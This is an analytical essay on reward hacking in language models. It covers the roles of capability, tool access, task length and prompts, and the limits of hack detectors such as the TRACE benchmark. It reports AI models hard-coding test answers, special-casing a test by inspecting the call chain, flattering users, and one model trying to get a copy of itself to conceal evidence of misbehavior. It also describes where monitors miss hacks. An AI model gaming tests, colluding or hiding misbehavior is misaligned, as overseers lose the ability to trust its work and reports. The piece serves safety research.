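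Capability can also reduce hacking, because a model that solves a problem honestly does not need to hard-code the answer. GPT-5 nano, a small model, produced most of the lists that Helff and colleagues found. Claude 4 hacked less than its predecessor, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than earlier models in METR's tests. So greater capability can raise or lower hacking, depending on whether skill at solving problems honestly grows faster than skill at exploiting the grader, and on how developers respond.

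Access to files and tools matters independently of both capability and pressure. A coding agent may be able to edit tests, read the scoring code or find out which test is running, whereas a policy that only writes an answer to a math question can't edit the stored answer. In one example from Anthropic, a faulty test expected an error for a valid version number. Opus 4 wrote code that checked the chain of function calls and returned the error only when that test had called it. A model without access to the test's name and contents could hardly have produced this solution, however long it was trained.

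Chat models and coding agents can differ in tool access as well as in the type of grader. InstructGPT's policy wrote text for a reward model, whereas reasoning models increasingly work in environments that contain files, programs and a verifier. If developers had given InstructGPT a terminal with a writable copy of its reward model, it might have been able to tamper with the score. It could not have tampered with a verifier running on a separate machine in this way. A comparison between chat models and coding agents therefore reflects how well developers protected the grader as well as which kind they used.

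Longer tasks give a model more chances to resort to a hack. In Anthropic's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote special cases only after repeated failures. Suppose that after each failed attempt a model has a 5% chance of giving up on an honest solution. The chance of a hack is 5% after one failure and

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

after 20. The model's tendency is the same in both cases. This could make models look more prone to hacking simply because users and evaluators give them harder and longer work than they gave chat models in 2022. Longer tasks also leave more room to notice a mistake and return to an honest method, so the true relation need not be this simple.

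More reasoning does not consistently increase hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of six commercial models, with the Claude models ranging from 2,480 to 16,000 tokens. All six hacked more often at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. The Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning, so longer thinking does not simply give a model more time to plan an exploit.

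Prompts also had large effects on exploit rates. When the researchers let models skip an impossible data-entry task, the exploit rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Explicit instructions not to use a particular exploit nearly eliminated it in the sales setting but helped less with programming. Each model's training was the same under both prompts, so two evaluators who word a task differently can find different hacking rates for reasons unrelated to optimization pressure.

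Models can hack even when the instructions are clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked Anthropic's impossible tasks 80% of the time when the prompt told it not to hard-code tests, about the same as without that instruction. A clear prompt removes ambiguity about what the user wants, but it helps only if training has taught the model to follow it.

### How much evidence a hack leaves

Some of the apparent difference between training with verifiers and training on preferences could come from what observers are able to see. Cheating on tests often leaves evidence in the code. An edited test file can be compared with the original, a lookup table contains the expected answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often labeled special cases in comments. A persuasive but wrong answer leaves no such evidence, and the people it persuades won't know to report it.

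Suppose a chat model and a coding agent both hack in 10% of their responses. If reviewers catch 60% of the coding agent's hacks but only 5% of the chat model's misleading answers, they will report rates of 6% for the coding agent and 0.5% for the chat model. The coding agent will seem twelve times as prone to hacking. The controlled studies of approval-seeking make such a difference in detection plausible, since RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to human raters.

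Even in code, detection is far from reliable. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested language models as detectors on 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which contained hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the sessions with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers reviewed them. The benchmark, TRACE, includes 54 kinds of hack, from changing tests to making code do well on a style check without improving it.

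The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it examined one session at a time and 63% when it could compare ten. These figures are easily mistaken for the share of hacks it caught. They are *macro F1* scores, which average the performance on hacked and honest sessions. For each group, F1 combines precision, the share of the detector's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of cases it finds:

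$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A detector can score worse than random guessing even if every hack it reports is real. On all 517 sessions, a detector that raised no false alarms but caught only 12% of the hacks would score about 45%, while random guessing would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved roughly this way on single sessions, with perfect precision but very low recall.

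That caution means a low rate reported by large-scale monitoring may mostly reflect missed hacks. Every detector improved when it compared several sessions and when the group included more honest examples. GRPO already samples several responses to each prompt, so a developer using it could make such comparisons during training. But the gain depends on having honest examples, and there may be few or none once an exploit has spread through the group.

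Deshpande and colleagues also measured how well the detectors identified the type of hack. The detectors scored roughly 0.6 to 0.95 on mechanical exploits such as modified tests, but between 0 and 0.4 on exploits that required understanding context or intent. They often dismissed a hack if the user had accepted the result or the coding model had openly described its shortcut. They were therefore weakest when identifying a hack meant disagreeing with a satisfied user, and sycophancy is hard to catch for the same reason.

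The benchmark uses synthetic sessions and deliberately subtle hacks, so its scores don't measure what share of hacks detectors miss in ordinary use. The detectors were the leading models of January 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the gap between mechanical and contextual hacks supports the suspicion that published rates overrepresent edited tests and hard-coded answers.

Better detection can also change what a model learns. If a developer penalizes only the hacks that a classifier flags, training still rewards the hacks it misses. In Anthropic's comparison on hack-prone problems, the rate of hacks flagged by classifiers fell by 91% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, while failures on hidden tests fell by 48%. The hidden tests also catch ordinary bugs, which could explain why failures fell less, and Anthropic does not say that it trained against those classifiers. Still, the 48% fall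 is probably the safer estimate of how much the code improved on those problems.

METR has a similar worry about future models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehavior reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI had detected it and shared information about it. METR would be more concerned if later models showed far less misbehavior and outsiders couldn't tell whether they had stopped misbehaving or had learned to hide it. In incidents that OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. OpenAI avoids training against the model's written reasoning partly to reduce the risk of hidden misbehavior, since penalizing suspicious reasoning could teach a model to leave it out.

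Some flaws in chat models are easier for users to notice than others. OpenAI's measurements missed the sycophancy of the April 2025 update, but a burst of user complaints made the problem clear within two days of the full release. Extreme flattery is obvious to many users, but slight overconfidence in an answer they cannot check is much harder to notice and would not prompt a similar burst of complaints.

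### The missing pressure-response curve

One could test the pressure explanation directly by plotting the hacking rates of released models against their amounts of reinforcement learning, but almost no model has both numbers available. In this table, a dash means the amount of reinforcement learning is missing.

| Model | Reported hacking | Reported amount of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
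| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | Sycophancy, without a rate | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% on impossible coding tasks | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% on the same tasks | – |
| o3 | 0.7% on HCAST, 30.4% on RE-Bench | Ten times o1's compute, but neither amount is public |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% more often than DeepSeek-V3 | 41,000 GPU-hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Highest detected rate in METR's agent software | – |

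Filling in the dashes would not be enough to draw the curve, because the rates come from different tasks and use different definitions of hacking. R1 has both numbers, but DeepSeek's base model and graders differed from everyone else's. Comparisons between companies also have the selection problem, since developers gave their longest runs to the graders they trusted most. Olmo-3 and its longer-trained successor, Olmo-3.1, allow a fairer comparison, but two points cannot show whether hacking rises steadily, jumps at some stage or levels off.

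The best data would come from running the same hacking tests at regular intervals during one training run and reporting the results separately for each environment. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave this question to future work. Some developers may already have the answer for their own models. Anthropic ran its hacking evaluations throughout Claude 4's training as an early warning system, but its system card reports only one rate per model for each evaluation.
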